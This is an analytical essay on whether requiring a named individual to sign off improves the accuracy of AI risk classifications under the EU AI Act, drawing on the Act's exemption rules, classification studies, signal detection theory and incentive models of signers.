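# Does Personal Sign-Off Make AI Risk Classifications More Accurate?

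## What is classified, who signs today, and what accuracy means

Risk classification means assigning an artificial intelligence (AI) system to a legal or internal risk category, which determines the duties that apply to it. A company that rates a system high-risk may have to test it, document it and arrange for people to oversee it, but if it rates the same system lower, it may have almost no duties. The organisation that builds or uses the system usually picks the category itself. It knows the system better than outsiders do, but it also has to carry out the duties that come with a high rating.

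One proposed remedy is personal sign-off, a rule that a named individual, the signer, must attest that the classification is correct. People may well check more carefully when they have to sign a statement. They may also protect themselves by rating everything high-risk, or sign whatever a colleague gives them. Nobody appears to have tested such a rule on AI classifications, so the evidence has to come from theory, laboratory experiments and fields such as auditing and engineering, where people already sign. Using that evidence requires knowing exactly which decision the signer would vouch for and what would make it right or wrong.

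The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is a good main example because it sets out a written test for high-risk systems and leaves companies to apply it to their own products.

### How the AI Act sorts systems

The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system (or has it developed) and markets it under its own name, from the deployer, who uses it. The provider classifies the system. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe this as a self-assessment under the supervision of market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that police products on sale. The provider assesses the system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The same software can therefore be high-risk in one product and not in another.

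The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the provision, lists two routes by which a system can become high-risk. Under the product route, in Article 6(1), a system must meet two conditions. It must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU product laws in Annex I (or be such a product itself), and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body. AI software that stops a lift when it detects a fault could qualify.

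The EU rewrote parts of this route in July 2026. The recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explain that the old definition of "safety component" was unclear and risked extending the high-risk class further than the risks justified. Under the enacted text, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, a component counts if its purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. A system that serves only convenience, efficiency or quality control unrelated to safety does not count. That exclusion does not apply if a failure would endanger health and safety, so the provider has to consider the effects of a failure as well as the system's purpose. The amendment also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act's own duties do not apply directly.

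The second route, in Article 6(2), covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas must also match a specific use on the list, which is exhaustive.

A match still does not settle the matter, because Article 6(3) lets the provider exempt its own system. The exemption is for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

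- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that someone has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system that falls under Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people, which roughly means automatically using personal data to evaluate something about them.

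The European Commission treats the four conditions as sufficient, with no separate test of whether the system is actually dangerous. It also wants providers to read them narrowly, as exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and in light of the requirement that the system not materially influence the decision. In practice, providers therefore still have to judge whether the system's influence is material, which is a question of degree.

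A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market, register the system in an EU database, and hand over the documentation if an authority asks. Under the Commission's draft, the documentation should describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, identify the condition that exempts it, and explain why it does no profiling.

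None of these high-risk duties applies yet, so there is no enforcement record. Regulation 2026/1744 moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the product route from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The guidelines are also unfinished. The European Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline in Article 6. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance vendor, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission appears not to have published one by early December. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

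### One CV tool goes through the test

Suppose a software company sells a tool that extracts degrees, employers and dates from job applicants' CVs and files them in a database that recruiters can search. This hypothetical tool closely follows examples in the draft guidelines.

The product route does not apply, since the tool is not part of a lift or any other regulated product. But point 4(a) of Annex III lists AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, including those that analyse and filter job applications, and the Commission wants those words read broadly. The tool is therefore high-risk unless the exemption applies.

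The next question is whether the profiling bar applies. The tool meets two of the three elements of profiling because it processes personal data and does so automatically. The third element is that the processing aims to evaluate something personal, such as how well someone will perform at work. Recording that an applicant has a chemistry degree from 2015 is not an evaluation of that kind.

The tool must still meet one of the four conditions in Article 6(3). The European Commission's draft lists an almost identical tool as exempt, because its function is limited and has no material impact on who gets the job. The example describes the tool as performing a narrow procedural task, which is point (a), but mistakenly cites point (d), which covers preparatory tasks. Elsewhere, the draft accepts that both points can apply to one task, so the tool is exempt either way. But a provider has to register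 the condition it relies on, and could reasonably be unsure which one to choose.

If the company adds a feature that gives each applicant a match score and shows the recruiter a "top five", the tool becomes high-risk. It then matches the Commission's lead example of a high-risk recruitment system. It stays high-risk even though the recruiter may override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to the decision. Scoring people's suitability probably also counts as profiling, which would rule out the exemption entirely. Requiring a human to approve each result does not make the tool exempt. On the Commission's reading, human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is procedural, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work.

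The awkward version lies between these two. Say the recruiter types in "five years' experience, Python, Berlin" and the tool returns matching applicants. A database "that can be searched by recruiters" is exempt. But another example in the draft, a tool that takes a recruiter's criteria, searches several sources including the agency's own CV databases and generates a shortlist, is high-risk. Presumably a plain keyword search belongs with the first and a search that works out who is a good match belongs with the second. A good deal of commercial software does something in the middle, and a careful person could classify it either way. (How often practitioners actually get the EU test wrong is a separate, empirical matter.)

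The classification also depends on more than the code. If the sales page promises to "find your best candidates in seconds", that promise is part of the intended purpose. The European Commission warns that a clause in the terms of service excluding high-risk uses does not help a provider whose marketing promotes those same uses. Splitting the ranking function into a separate module does not help either, because the Commission assesses modules together if their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. A deployer that turns the exempt database into a ranking tool can also change the classification, and may take on the provider's obligations. Whoever vouches for the classification therefore needs to know what the engineers built, what the sales team promised and how the product works with others.

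### Nobody signs the exemption

The Act does require a signature elsewhere, on the EU declaration of conformity that the provider must draw up for each high-risk system. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 47* describes the declaration as a signed statement that the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The provider keeps it for ten years and shows it to authorities on request. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex V* lists the declaration's contents, which include the signer's name and function, the party they signed for, and the signature itself.

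An individual signs this declaration, but attests only that the system complies with the rules on such things as data quality and human oversight. The statement does not cover whether the system belongs in the high-risk class. Responsibility also stays with the company. The provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility, and in the Bauer Group's *Template*, a company's model form for the declaration, the individual signs "for and on behalf of" the provider. The form warns of penalties of up to EUR 15 million or 3% of global annual turnover, amounts clearly meant for companies.

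More important, the declaration exists only for systems that the provider has already rated high-risk. If the provider decides that its CV tool is exempt, nobody signs anything. Article 6(4) requires a documented assessment but no named author, and the Commission's description of what the file should contain includes no signatory. For the database entry, the European Commission's *Annex VIII* now lists the name and contact details of the provider and of anyone who files on its behalf, but no attestation from either. Yet these exemption decisions are where underclassification would occur, meaning that a system is rated lower-risk than a correct reading of the facts and the rules would support.

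The July 2026 amendment also reduced the information published about exempted systems. Providers must still register these systems, and the recitals call registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. But the amendment deleted points 7 and 9 from Section B of Annex VIII, which governs these entries. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex VIII* preserves the old wording, in which point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" for treating the system as not high-risk and point 9 required a list of the EU countries where the provider had marketed it. An outsider who looks up the CV tool will now find its purpose, its status and the condition the provider relies on, but no reasons. The Commission's May draft encourages companies that buy AI systems to check this database as part of their due diligence, but they will see only the same entry, since only an authority can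 demand the full assessment.

A further, arguably larger gap concerns providers that conclude their system was never on the Annex III list. They have no duty to document or register it, unlike a provider that accepts that its system falls under Annex III and then claims the exemption. The draft guidelines include legitimate cases, such as a tool that only flags discriminatory wording in job advertisements. But a provider could reach the same conclusion wrongly, and there would be no file or database entry. A sign-off rule that covered only exemption claims would miss these errors and might encourage some of them, since a person who did not want to sign could argue that the system was out of scope.

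The Act provides for a check after the fact instead of a signature. *Article 80*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a market surveillance authority to evaluate an exempted system if it has sufficient reason to think the system is really high-risk. The authority applies the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines, so the guidelines matter a good deal in practice, whatever their formal status. If the authority finds that the system is high-risk, it orders the provider to make it comply by a deadline. The provider is fined if it misses the deadline, or if it misclassified the system to get around the requirements. A provider that made an honest mistake and corrects it in time pays no fine under this article. Article 80 does not apply to the employee who wrote the assessment.

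### The parts of a sign-off rule

"Make someone sign for it" sounds like a single measure, but it bundles together several that can come apart.

The first is the signer's name, which lets an authority or an employer know whom to ask. The second is the statement being signed. "This system is not high-risk" is a much stronger claim than "I know of no reason to doubt this classification", and "I followed the company's procedure" is only a claim about what the signer did. The third is a duty to inquire, which specifies what the signer must do before signing, such as reading the file, trying the tool or talking to the sales team. Without this duty, a signer can be sincere and know almost nothing about the system. The fourth is a penalty, which can fall on the signer or the employer and can apply to every error or only to careless or deliberate ones. The fifth is later verification, an independent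 check after signing of whether the statement was true. If nobody checks, penalties for false statements will rarely be imposed.

The AI Act already contains some of these parts, though it distributes them unevenly.

| Part | Declaration of conformity (high-risk systems) | Exemption claim under Article 6(3) |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Name and function of the individual who signs | Provider, plus anyone who files the entry for it |
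| Statement | The system meets the high-risk requirements | A given condition applies; the reasons stay in the provider's file |
| Duty to inquire | On the provider, through the conformity assessment | On the provider, which must document its assessment |
| Penalty | On the provider | On the provider, for deliberate circumvention or failure to correct |
| Later verification | Authorities can request the declaration | Authorities can request the file, and must evaluate the system if they have sufficient reason for doubt |

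A legislator could add an individual's name to the right-hand column and change nothing else, or could add random inspections or a prescribed list of checks without naming anyone. If a signature rule in another field improved accuracy, it matters a great deal which part of the rule caused the improvement, because the AI version might not include that part.

### Two kinds of error

An AI classification is accurate if it matches what a correct reading of the facts and the rules would give. That answer is not always easy to establish. An authority may supply it after an evaluation, and a court may overrule the authority. A case like the searchable CV database may have no settled answer until somebody litigates. Any measured error rate will therefore include some plain mistakes and some reasonable disagreements.

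A classification can be wrong in two directions. Underclassification means that the high-risk duties do not apply when they should, so a tool that ranks job applicants could reach the market without the testing and oversight the law requires. Overclassification means that a system is rated as higher-risk than a correct reading would rate it, so those duties are imposed where they are not due. The provider of a harmless filing tool then pays for compliance work the law did not require, or decides not to sell the tool.

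Sign-off could lead companies to catch more high-risk systems but classify fewer systems correctly overall. As a hypothetical example, suppose 200 of 1,000 systems are truly high-risk. Before sign-off, companies correctly flag 120 of the 200 and wrongly flag 40 of the other 800, so they classify 880 systems correctly, or 88%. After sign-off, they correctly flag 170 and wrongly flag 240, so they classify 730 correctly, or 73%.

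Sign-off lowered the share of correct classifications, but that measure treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A company that called all 1,000 systems low-risk would score 80%, better than the signers, while missing every high-risk system. It makes more sense to weight each error by how serious it is. If a miss has weight *M* and a false alarm has weight *F*, the weighted total of errors is 80*M* + 40*F* before sign-off and 30*M* + 240*F* afterwards. Sign-off removed 50 misses and added 200 false alarms, so it improved the result only if a miss is more than four times as serious as a false alarm.

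A missed high-risk system may do more harm than a false alarm. A ranking tool that escapes the rules may affect thousands of applicants, while a false alarm mostly costs one company money. But the relevant misses are the 50 that sign-off catches. If more cautious signers start by flagging the systems closest to the high-risk threshold, those 50 may well be less dangerous than the average high-risk system.

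Sign-off might affect the signer in two ways. One is a threshold shift, in which the signer becomes more or less ready to say "high-risk" without knowing any more about the system. Someone who used to flag a CV tool only if it ranked people might begin to flag anything that processes a CV, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms. The other is better discrimination, a greater ability to tell high-risk from low-risk systems. A signer who opens the tool and finds out what its search function does can avoid both kinds of error. In the example, if sign-off led companies to flag 150 of the 200 high-risk systems and only 20 of the 800 others, they would get 93% right, which would be an improvement however the two kinds of error were weighted.

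Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, puts a number on the difference. Imagine that each system gives the signer some impression of riskiness, that these impressions form one bell curve for low-risk systems and another of equal width for high-risk ones, and that the signer flags everything above a threshold. Discrimination is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, measured in standard deviations:

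*d′* = *z*(share of high-risk systems flagged) − *z*(share of low-risk systems flagged)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. Moving the threshold changes both shares but leaves *d′* where it was.

| Illustration | Correctly flagged (of 200) | Wrongly flagged (of 800) | Correct overall | *d′* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before sign-off | 120 | 40 | 88% | 1.90 |
| After sign-off | 170 | 240 | 73% | 1.56 |
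| Threshold shift alone | 170 | about 156 | about 81% | 1.90 |
| Better discrimination | 150 | 20 | 93% | 2.63 |

On this model, the signers in the example have become more cautious and also somewhat worse at telling systems apart. A pure threshold shift would have caught the same 170 systems with about 156 false alarms, and it would have been worthwhile if a miss was at least about 2.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The model assumes bell curves, which real classifications need not follow. But even without that assumption, a rise in the number of high-risk systems caught is not evidence of better judgement unless we also know how the number of false alarms changed.

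An authority is least likely to have that second figure. Article 80 provides a procedure for systems that the provider has rated as not high-risk, but there is no equivalent for systems rated too high. If an authority re-examined every system in the example that its provider had not flagged, it would find 80 errors among 840 systems (9.5%) before sign-off and 30 among 590 (5.1%) afterwards. It would conclude that sign-off had cut the error rate nearly in half, without having examined the 240 companies with needless high-risk ratings.

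## How often AI systems are put in the wrong risk category

Measuring an error rate requires knowing the correct classifications, and few of these exist yet under the AI Act because it has no enforcement record. Most researchers have instead recorded where people had trouble classifying systems, or whether they agreed with one another. One small experiment did mark answers right or wrong.

### Errors on the easy cases

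*Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach* (Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues, 2024) reports a study of 16 people who worked in AI-related fields, seven of them with a legal background. Each person sorted eight short descriptions of AI systems into four classes: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk (which mostly means telling users they are dealing with AI) and minimal-risk. They classified four systems using only the relevant parts of the EU AI Act, and the other four using a decision tree, a chart of questions that leads to a category. The researchers rotated the descriptions so that each one received eight answers with the tree and eight without.

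Four of the descriptions were "obvious" cases that the Act discusses, such as a spam filter. The other four came from papers that had presented them as difficult. The researchers graded answers only for the obvious cases, since the difficult ones had no agreed answer, but they measured how much raters agreed on both sets. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than by chance.

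| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |
| Agreement, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Agreement, difficult cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |

Each condition had 32 answers, so those percentages are 21 and 23 correct answers. The tree's apparent benefit is therefore two answers, which could easily be luck. The error rate of roughly three in ten, on cases chosen for being easy, is more informative. Agreement was also poor throughout. Researchers usually consider an alpha below 0.67 too low even for tentative conclusions, and the participants with legal backgrounds reached only 0.51 on the obvious cases without the tree.

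On the difficult cases, the decision tree lowered agreement almost to chance. This may be partly because its first question asks whether the system could significantly harm fundamental rights and EU values, and people who answer that differently follow different branches from the start.

Not all of these disagreements matter for the high-risk duties. People using the tree disagreed about five of the eight systems, but in three of those the dispute did not cross the line between high-risk and anything lower. They disagreed, for example, about whether a tool that predicts reoffending was high-risk or prohibited. However, nearly half classified a system that recognises patients' emotions as limited-risk, which was an underclassification according to the researchers' high-risk answer. That answer may be open to question, because Hanif and colleagues list emotion recognition among the changes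 that the final Act made to Annex III. The correct category may have been less obvious under the draft used in the study.

The experiment used the 2021 draft of the AI Act, which did not contain the Article 6(3) exemption. Its results therefore give no error rate for exemption claims, the decisions that nobody currently signs.

### Where practitioners get stuck

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) used the final text of the Act and had people classify systems from their own work. All 78 participants worked for one global company with more than 100,000 employees. They answered questions in a web-based decision tree about whether the Act covered the system, whether the system was prohibited, whether it fell under either high-risk route and whether the exemption applied. Two legal experts had checked the questions. Participants could also open explanations of legal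 terms, worked examples, the Act's articles and an expert's contact details.

In the first phase, 11 people each classified one real system while sharing their screen with at least two researchers. One system monitored train CCTV for fights, and another controlled heating and ventilation in buildings. Participants struggled to decide whether their product was an "AI system", and they struggled even more with the term "safety component". The Act defined that term differently from EU machinery law, so someone who knew the machinery rules could apply the wrong definition without noticing. (The July 2026 amendment has since rewritten the Act's definition.) When answering the tool's questions about prohibited practices, several people considered how someone might misuse their system instead of what it was for, which often led them to misclassify it. This mistake presumably makes ratings too high,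 while misreading "safety component" could make them too high or too low.

Ten of the 11 participants answered a follow-up questionnaire, and five of them felt confident about classifying a system on their own with the tool. The sessions may have inflated that number, since the researchers sometimes explained a question when a participant asked.

In the second phase, 67 people used the tool without an observer while the software logged what they opened. Afterwards, 21 of them reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine named the question about the product route. Answering it requires detailed knowledge of about 20 EU laws, which few engineers or product managers have.

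Only six users (8.96%) opened the expert contact, although in the questionnaire users rated access to an expert above every other kind of help. At least 15 of the 21 users who had difficulty finished without opening it. Some of them may have found what they needed in the definitions and examples, which users opened most often.

Schnitzer and colleagues report that practitioners misclassified systems, but not how many did so, and they did not check the classifications against a verified answer. Their figures for confidence and difficulty do not measure accuracy, since people can be confident and wrong, or find a question difficult and still get it right. The participants also worked without the lawyers and specialists that a company of that size employs, so the results probably apply better to small firms than to the participants' own employer.

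### Systems that reviewers could not place

Even professional reviewers cannot classify some AI systems. appliedAI's *AI Act* (2023), a report by a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, covers 106 systems for ordinary company functions such as purchasing, accounting and customer service. The reviewers rated 18% of them high-risk and 42% low-risk, thought one system might be prohibited, and could not classify the remaining 40%. The share of high-risk systems in the sample could therefore have been between 18% and 58%.

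The difficulty varied widely by department. In human resources, the reviewers rated nine of the ten systems high-risk, but in accounting and finance they could not place seven of ten. Many of their questions were about what a legal term covers. For example, they could not tell whether a predictive maintenance system counts as a safety component if it warns that a machine is about to fail but is not part of the machine. They also did not know whether a company that is legally required to look for money laundering does so on behalf of the police.

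These figures are also out of date, because the reviewers worked from drafts of the Act. According to appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which makes the classifications public, missing details about some systems, not only unclear law, contributed to the 40% of unclear results, and the analysis did not consider the Article 6(3) exemption.

A newer study applied the final Act to 628 German AI startups. For appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, a language model helped to classify 2,451 uses of AI from the companies' websites and product materials, and people then reviewed the results. They still could not classify 69 of the startups, or 11%. That is well below 40%, but the samples and methods differ too much to conclude that the final Act is clearer. Of the other 559 startups, 25.4% had at least one high-risk use, whereas the European Commission had estimated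 in 2021 that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. (The two figures are not quite comparable, because the institute counted each startup by its riskiest use.)

In both reports, outsiders classified the products, so neither measures how often companies misclassify their own. The appliedAI Institute acknowledges that its reviewers may have made mistakes.

### When experts disagree

In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) asked five AI ethics experts to assess the output of TERE4AI, a tool that reads a software project's documentation and works out its risk level under the Act. In November 2026 the tool rated two open-source systems high-risk. All five experts agreed about the first, which ranks job applicants' CVs. The second outlines structures in medical scans and predicts body statistics from them.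 Three experts called it high-risk, one prohibited, and one could not tell.

TERE4AI had put the imaging system under biometric categorisation, which roughly means sorting people into groups by their physical characteristics. Two of the experts, including one who had also chosen high-risk, said the documentation alone did not support applying that rule. The documentation was thin for both systems. TERE4AI looks for 44 facts about each system, and it found only six for the CV tool and five for the imaging system.

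The researchers picked the imaging tool because its classification was contestable, so this split should not be taken as typical. On the other hand, the experts saw the tool's answer before giving their own, which may have drawn them towards it. They were also not lawyers, so specialists in the Act might not split in the same way.

People also disagree about risk when they use categories other than the Act's. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in the UK with 30 police officers, community representatives and academics. Small groups rated 13 police uses of AI as green (deploy with minimal checks), amber (deploy only in specific contexts, with rigorous checks) or red (do not deploy). One group rated the transcription and translation of calls and interviews green, three rated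 it amber and one red.

The green group focused on legal compliance, data security and training. The red group worried that the software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, and that Black people would suffer most. Participants were more relaxed about recordings that would not be used as evidence than about transcripts for court. Some of the disagreement was therefore probably about which use the groups had in mind. A fuller description of the use might have settled that part, but it would not settle how much weight to give the harm.

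Agreement also does not guarantee accuracy. All four groups that rated the prediction of reoffending chose red. They made no legal mistake, because they were judging what the police ought to do. But the reference answer for a similar tool in the decision-tree experiment was high-risk, which the law permits if certain duties are met. If a company's reviewers applied the same moral judgment to a legal classification, they could agree unanimously on the wrong answer. Hanif and colleagues saw signs of this among participants with ethics expertise, several of whom tended to classify everything as prohibited.

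Judging whether the imaging tool is classified accurately requires a correct answer to compare against. A court ruling could provide one, but researchers who cannot wait for a ruling can write test cases with the answer chosen in advance. In *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*, Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 339 fictional scenarios, each designed to fit a chosen risk level, and then tested how well an AI system could identify that level. This makes accuracy easy to score, but real products do not come with a category chosen in advance.

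Expert answers work as a standard for the CV tool but not for the imaging tool. Only three of the ten possible pairs among the five experts gave the same answer on the imaging tool, so an answer that matched one expert's would usually be wrong by another's.

We should probably count a classification as an error if it differs from the one competent people agree on once they know the facts. If they still disagree, we can only ask whether a competent person could defend the classification. If personal sign-off led companies to rate more of these contested systems high-risk, that would be evidence that their threshold had shifted, but we could not tell from it whether their classifications had become more accurate.

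### Four causes of error

The searchable CV database described earlier can go wrong for four quite different reasons:

- **Ambiguity in the rules.** A careful lawyer knows exactly what the search function does and still cannot say whether it makes the tool high-risk.
- **Lack of expertise.** An engineer classifies the tool without knowing that profiling rules out the exemption.
- **Carelessness.** A compliance officer knows the rules but never opens the tool or reads the sales page.
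- **Self-interest.** A product manager realises that the tool ranks applicants, but calls this "sorting" because a high-risk rating would delay the launch.

We can tell the causes of these errors apart by asking whether a clearer rule, more knowledge, another hour of work or a different incentive would have changed the classification. None of the studies separates errors this way, so the share due to each cause is unknown.

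The evidence is strongest for ambiguity, which personal sign-off can do very little to resolve. Signing the form does not settle what "materially influencing" a decision means or where one system ends and the next begins. The appliedAI Institute gives the example of a recruitment platform that combines CV screening, video interview analysis, an assistant that drafts interview notes and a dashboard of candidate feedback. Taken separately, the first two are high-risk and the others are not. A company takes on unnecessary duties if it draws the boundary too widely and may miss duties it has if it draws the boundary too narrowly.

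Worked examples look more promising than signatures for reducing errors, because practitioners using the decision-tree tool opened them more often than any other help. The European Commission's draft guidelines include such examples, but the guidelines appeared after both decision-tree studies, so neither study can show whether their examples reduce errors.

It is less clear whether sign-off would reduce errors caused by lack of expertise. Schnitzer and colleagues concluded that accurate classification takes legal and technical knowledge as well as familiarity with the field in which the system will operate. The *Quantitative study about the estimated impact of the AI Act* (2023), which also used a draft, reports that only the computer scientists on a mixed team recognised some of the high-risk cases. A single signer will often lack some of the necessary knowledge. Signing does not supply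 it, but may give the signer a reason to ask someone who has it. A rule could also restrict who may sign, but then much of any gain in accuracy would come from the signer's qualifications.

Sign-off could most obviously help by reducing carelessness, but nobody has measured how common carelessness is, and the available evidence is only suggestive. In the experiment by Hanif and colleagues, people spent an average of about 100 seconds on each system, and many of the practitioners who had difficulty with the web tool never sought out the expert. But these were research exercises, with no consequences for wrong answers. People may take more care when their employer's legal duties depend on the answer, or less if the form is one of many they have to complete.

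A careful reviewer may also decline to classify a system until they have more information. *Atlas of AI Risks* (Bogucka, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2024) compared a language model's risk labels for 138 uses of facial recognition with the judgements of human reviewers, including compliance experts. The model labelled 14 uses low-risk when the reviewers thought there was too little information to decide. A signer accountable for those labels might well have asked for more information first.

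Sign-off might also reduce misclassification caused by self-interest, at least if the signer has more to lose from a false statement than to gain from a low rating. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which a company chooses whichever interpretation of risk suits it. For example, a provider that estimates the probability of harm from the harms it has recorded could collect so little data that it records none, then put the probability at zero. The argument is theoretical, without observed cases. And since the exemption involves no separate test of danger, a provider might gain more by playing down the tool's influence on decisions than by understating the probability of harm.

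Where the rules support two readings, a self-interested provider can choose the one that is cheaper to comply with without saying anything false, and a signer can honestly sign it. Sign-off should therefore have more effect on a manager who hides a ranking function than on one who chooses the convenient reading of a rule that is truly unclear.

It is unclear whether companies choose the higher or lower risk category when they are in doubt. Gasiola and colleagues expect providers to push for lower ratings, while appliedAI assumed that companies would choose high-risk to be safe. Neither tested the assumption. A more cautious signer will mostly add false alarms if companies already choose the higher category, but could catch systems that should have been high-risk if they choose the lower one.

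## What theory predicts a signer will do

When signers are unsure how to classify a system, their choice should depend partly on how much each possible mistake would harm them personally. A short calculation shows how, and why a sign-off rule could lead signers to check carefully in one company and sign without reading in another.

### The signer's threshold

Suppose a compliance officer has to sign the rating of the CV tool and thinks it is high-risk with probability *p*. Let *F* be what the officer personally loses by wrongly rating it high-risk, such as a quarrel with the product team or a smaller bonus. Let *M* be the expected personal loss from wrongly rating it low-risk, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance that someone discovers the error. (Earlier, the same letters stood for how serious the two errors are for everyone. Here they cover only the signer's own losses.)

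Signing "high-risk" is a mistake only if the tool is really low-risk, so it costs the officer (1 − *p*)*F* on average. Signing "low-risk" costs *pM*. "High-risk" is therefore the cheaper answer when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

What the officer knows about the tool affects only the left side, and penalties and rewards affect only the right. So a new penalty alone only shifts the threshold.

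The three cases below use invented numbers. In each, the officer starts with a probability of 0.2 that the system is high-risk, the same share as in the earlier example of 1,000 systems. The penalty for a miss could be 12 units in all three, with a 5% chance of discovery in the first row and 50% in the others.

| Illustration | *F* | *M* | Threshold | Rating without an examination | Most that a perfect examination is worth |
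|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial pressure, weak checking | 5 | 0.6 | 0.89 | Low-risk | 0.12 |
| Heavy liability, caution almost free | 0.2 | 6 | 0.03 | High-risk | 0.16 |
| Both errors costly | 5 | 6 | 0.45 | Low-risk | 1.2 |

Officers can classify defensively in either direction. An officer under commercial pressure signs "low-risk" even when 80% sure that the tool is high-risk, while an officer facing heavy liability signs "high-risk" even when there is only a 4% chance that it is.

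A low threshold can be appropriate. If a miss is four times as serious for society as a false alarm, the best threshold for society is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. By that standard, even the officer for whom both errors have consequences, with a threshold of 0.45, is too reluctant to say "high-risk".

The formula probably understates the effect of commercial pressure, because a product team that wants to launch will resent a high rating whether or not it is right. If the pressured officer loses the 5 units for every high rating, they compare a sure loss of 5 with an expected loss of at most 0.6, and sign "low-risk" even when certain that the system is high-risk.

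### When an examination is worth the trouble

Besides choosing an answer, the officer can open the tool, read the sales page and talk to the engineers, all of which takes time.

Without an examination, the officer picks the rating with the lower expected loss, which is the smaller of 0.2*M* and 0.8*F*. A perfect examination would remove exactly that loss, shown in the last column of the table. If the effort of an examination is equivalent to losing half a unit, only the officer who would lose a lot from either error will do one.

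Signing unread and rating everything high can therefore have the same cause, which is that only one of the two errors would hurt the signer much. Neither the pressured officer, who loses little from a miss, nor the heavily liable officer, who loses little from a false alarm, has a reason to find out how risky the tool is. The first can safely answer "low-risk" and the second "high-risk", whatever the tool does.

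Real examinations are imperfect, which reduces their value. Suppose one flags 80% of high-risk systems and 10% of low-risk ones. A flag raises the officer's probability that the system is high-risk from 0.2 to 0.67, and a clean result lowers it to about 0.05. But 0.67 is below the pressured officer's threshold of 0.89, and 0.05 is above the heavily liable officer's threshold of 0.03. Neither would change the rating after either result, so the examination is worth nothing to them. It is worth 0.56 to the officer who faces serious consequences for both errors.

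With this examination and this prior, the result can change the rating only if a miss costs the signer between half as much and 18 times as much as a false alarm. Raising the penalty for a miss therefore makes the examination more valuable at first, then less. If *F* stays at 5, the examination is worth nothing until *M* passes 2.5. Its value peaks at 2.8 when *M* is 20 and falls back to zero when *M* reaches 90. A legislator who sees penalties improve checking at first could easily raise them so far that they only add caution.

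Doctors face a similar choice. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, derived two probabilities of disease between which a test is worth doing. Below the lower one, the doctor should withhold treatment without testing, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Suppose a perfect examination means a loss of half a unit. For the officer who loses heavily from either error, it is worth doing when the probability that a system is high-risk is between about 0.08 and 0.90. So this officer will still sign for an obvious spam filter without examining it, which is reasonable. The heavily liable officer will never examine a system, because calling a harmless one high-risk means a loss of only 0.2 units, less than the loss from examining it.

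### Reporting everything to be safe

The best-developed theory of over-cautious reporting comes from research on money laundering. Banks must report suspicious transfers, and US authorities fined them for failing to report one but not for reporting an innocent transfer. Takáts (2006) models this arrangement in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*.

In the model, a bank handles a single transfer that may be money laundering. The bank can spend money to monitor the transfer and get a signal that is right more often than not. It then decides whether to file a report, at a small cost. The report is only a yes or a no, so the bank cannot convey how suspicious it is, and nobody can check afterwards what it knew. The government decides how hard to investigate reported and unreported transfers. It fines the bank only if it proves laundering in a transfer the bank did not report.

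If the fine is low, the bank would rather risk paying it than monitor. With a moderate fine, the bank monitors and reports only what looks suspicious. With a high fine, it still monitors but reports everything, because even a transfer that looks clean might turn out to be laundering. The reports then don't help the government decide where to look, so it prosecutes no more laundering than if the bank had reported nothing. Society is worse off than with no fine, because it has also paid for the monitoring and the paperwork.

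A suitable moderate fine does not always exist. In Takáts's model, there is one only if monitoring is cheap enough compared with filing a report:

*m* ≤ *c* (1 − *α*)(2*δ* − 1) / (1 − *δ*)

Here *m* is the cost of monitoring, *c* the cost of a report, *α* the prior probability of laundering and *δ* the chance that the signal is right. With a prior of 0.2 and a signal that is right 90% of the time, monitoring can cost up to 6.4 times as much as a report. If the signal is right only 70% of the time, the limit drops to about 1.1 times. This is discouraging for AI classification, because a signer who carefully examines something like the searchable CV database may still be nearly as unsure as before. When the rules are that unclear, there may be no penalty that gets people both to examine systems and to tell them apart.

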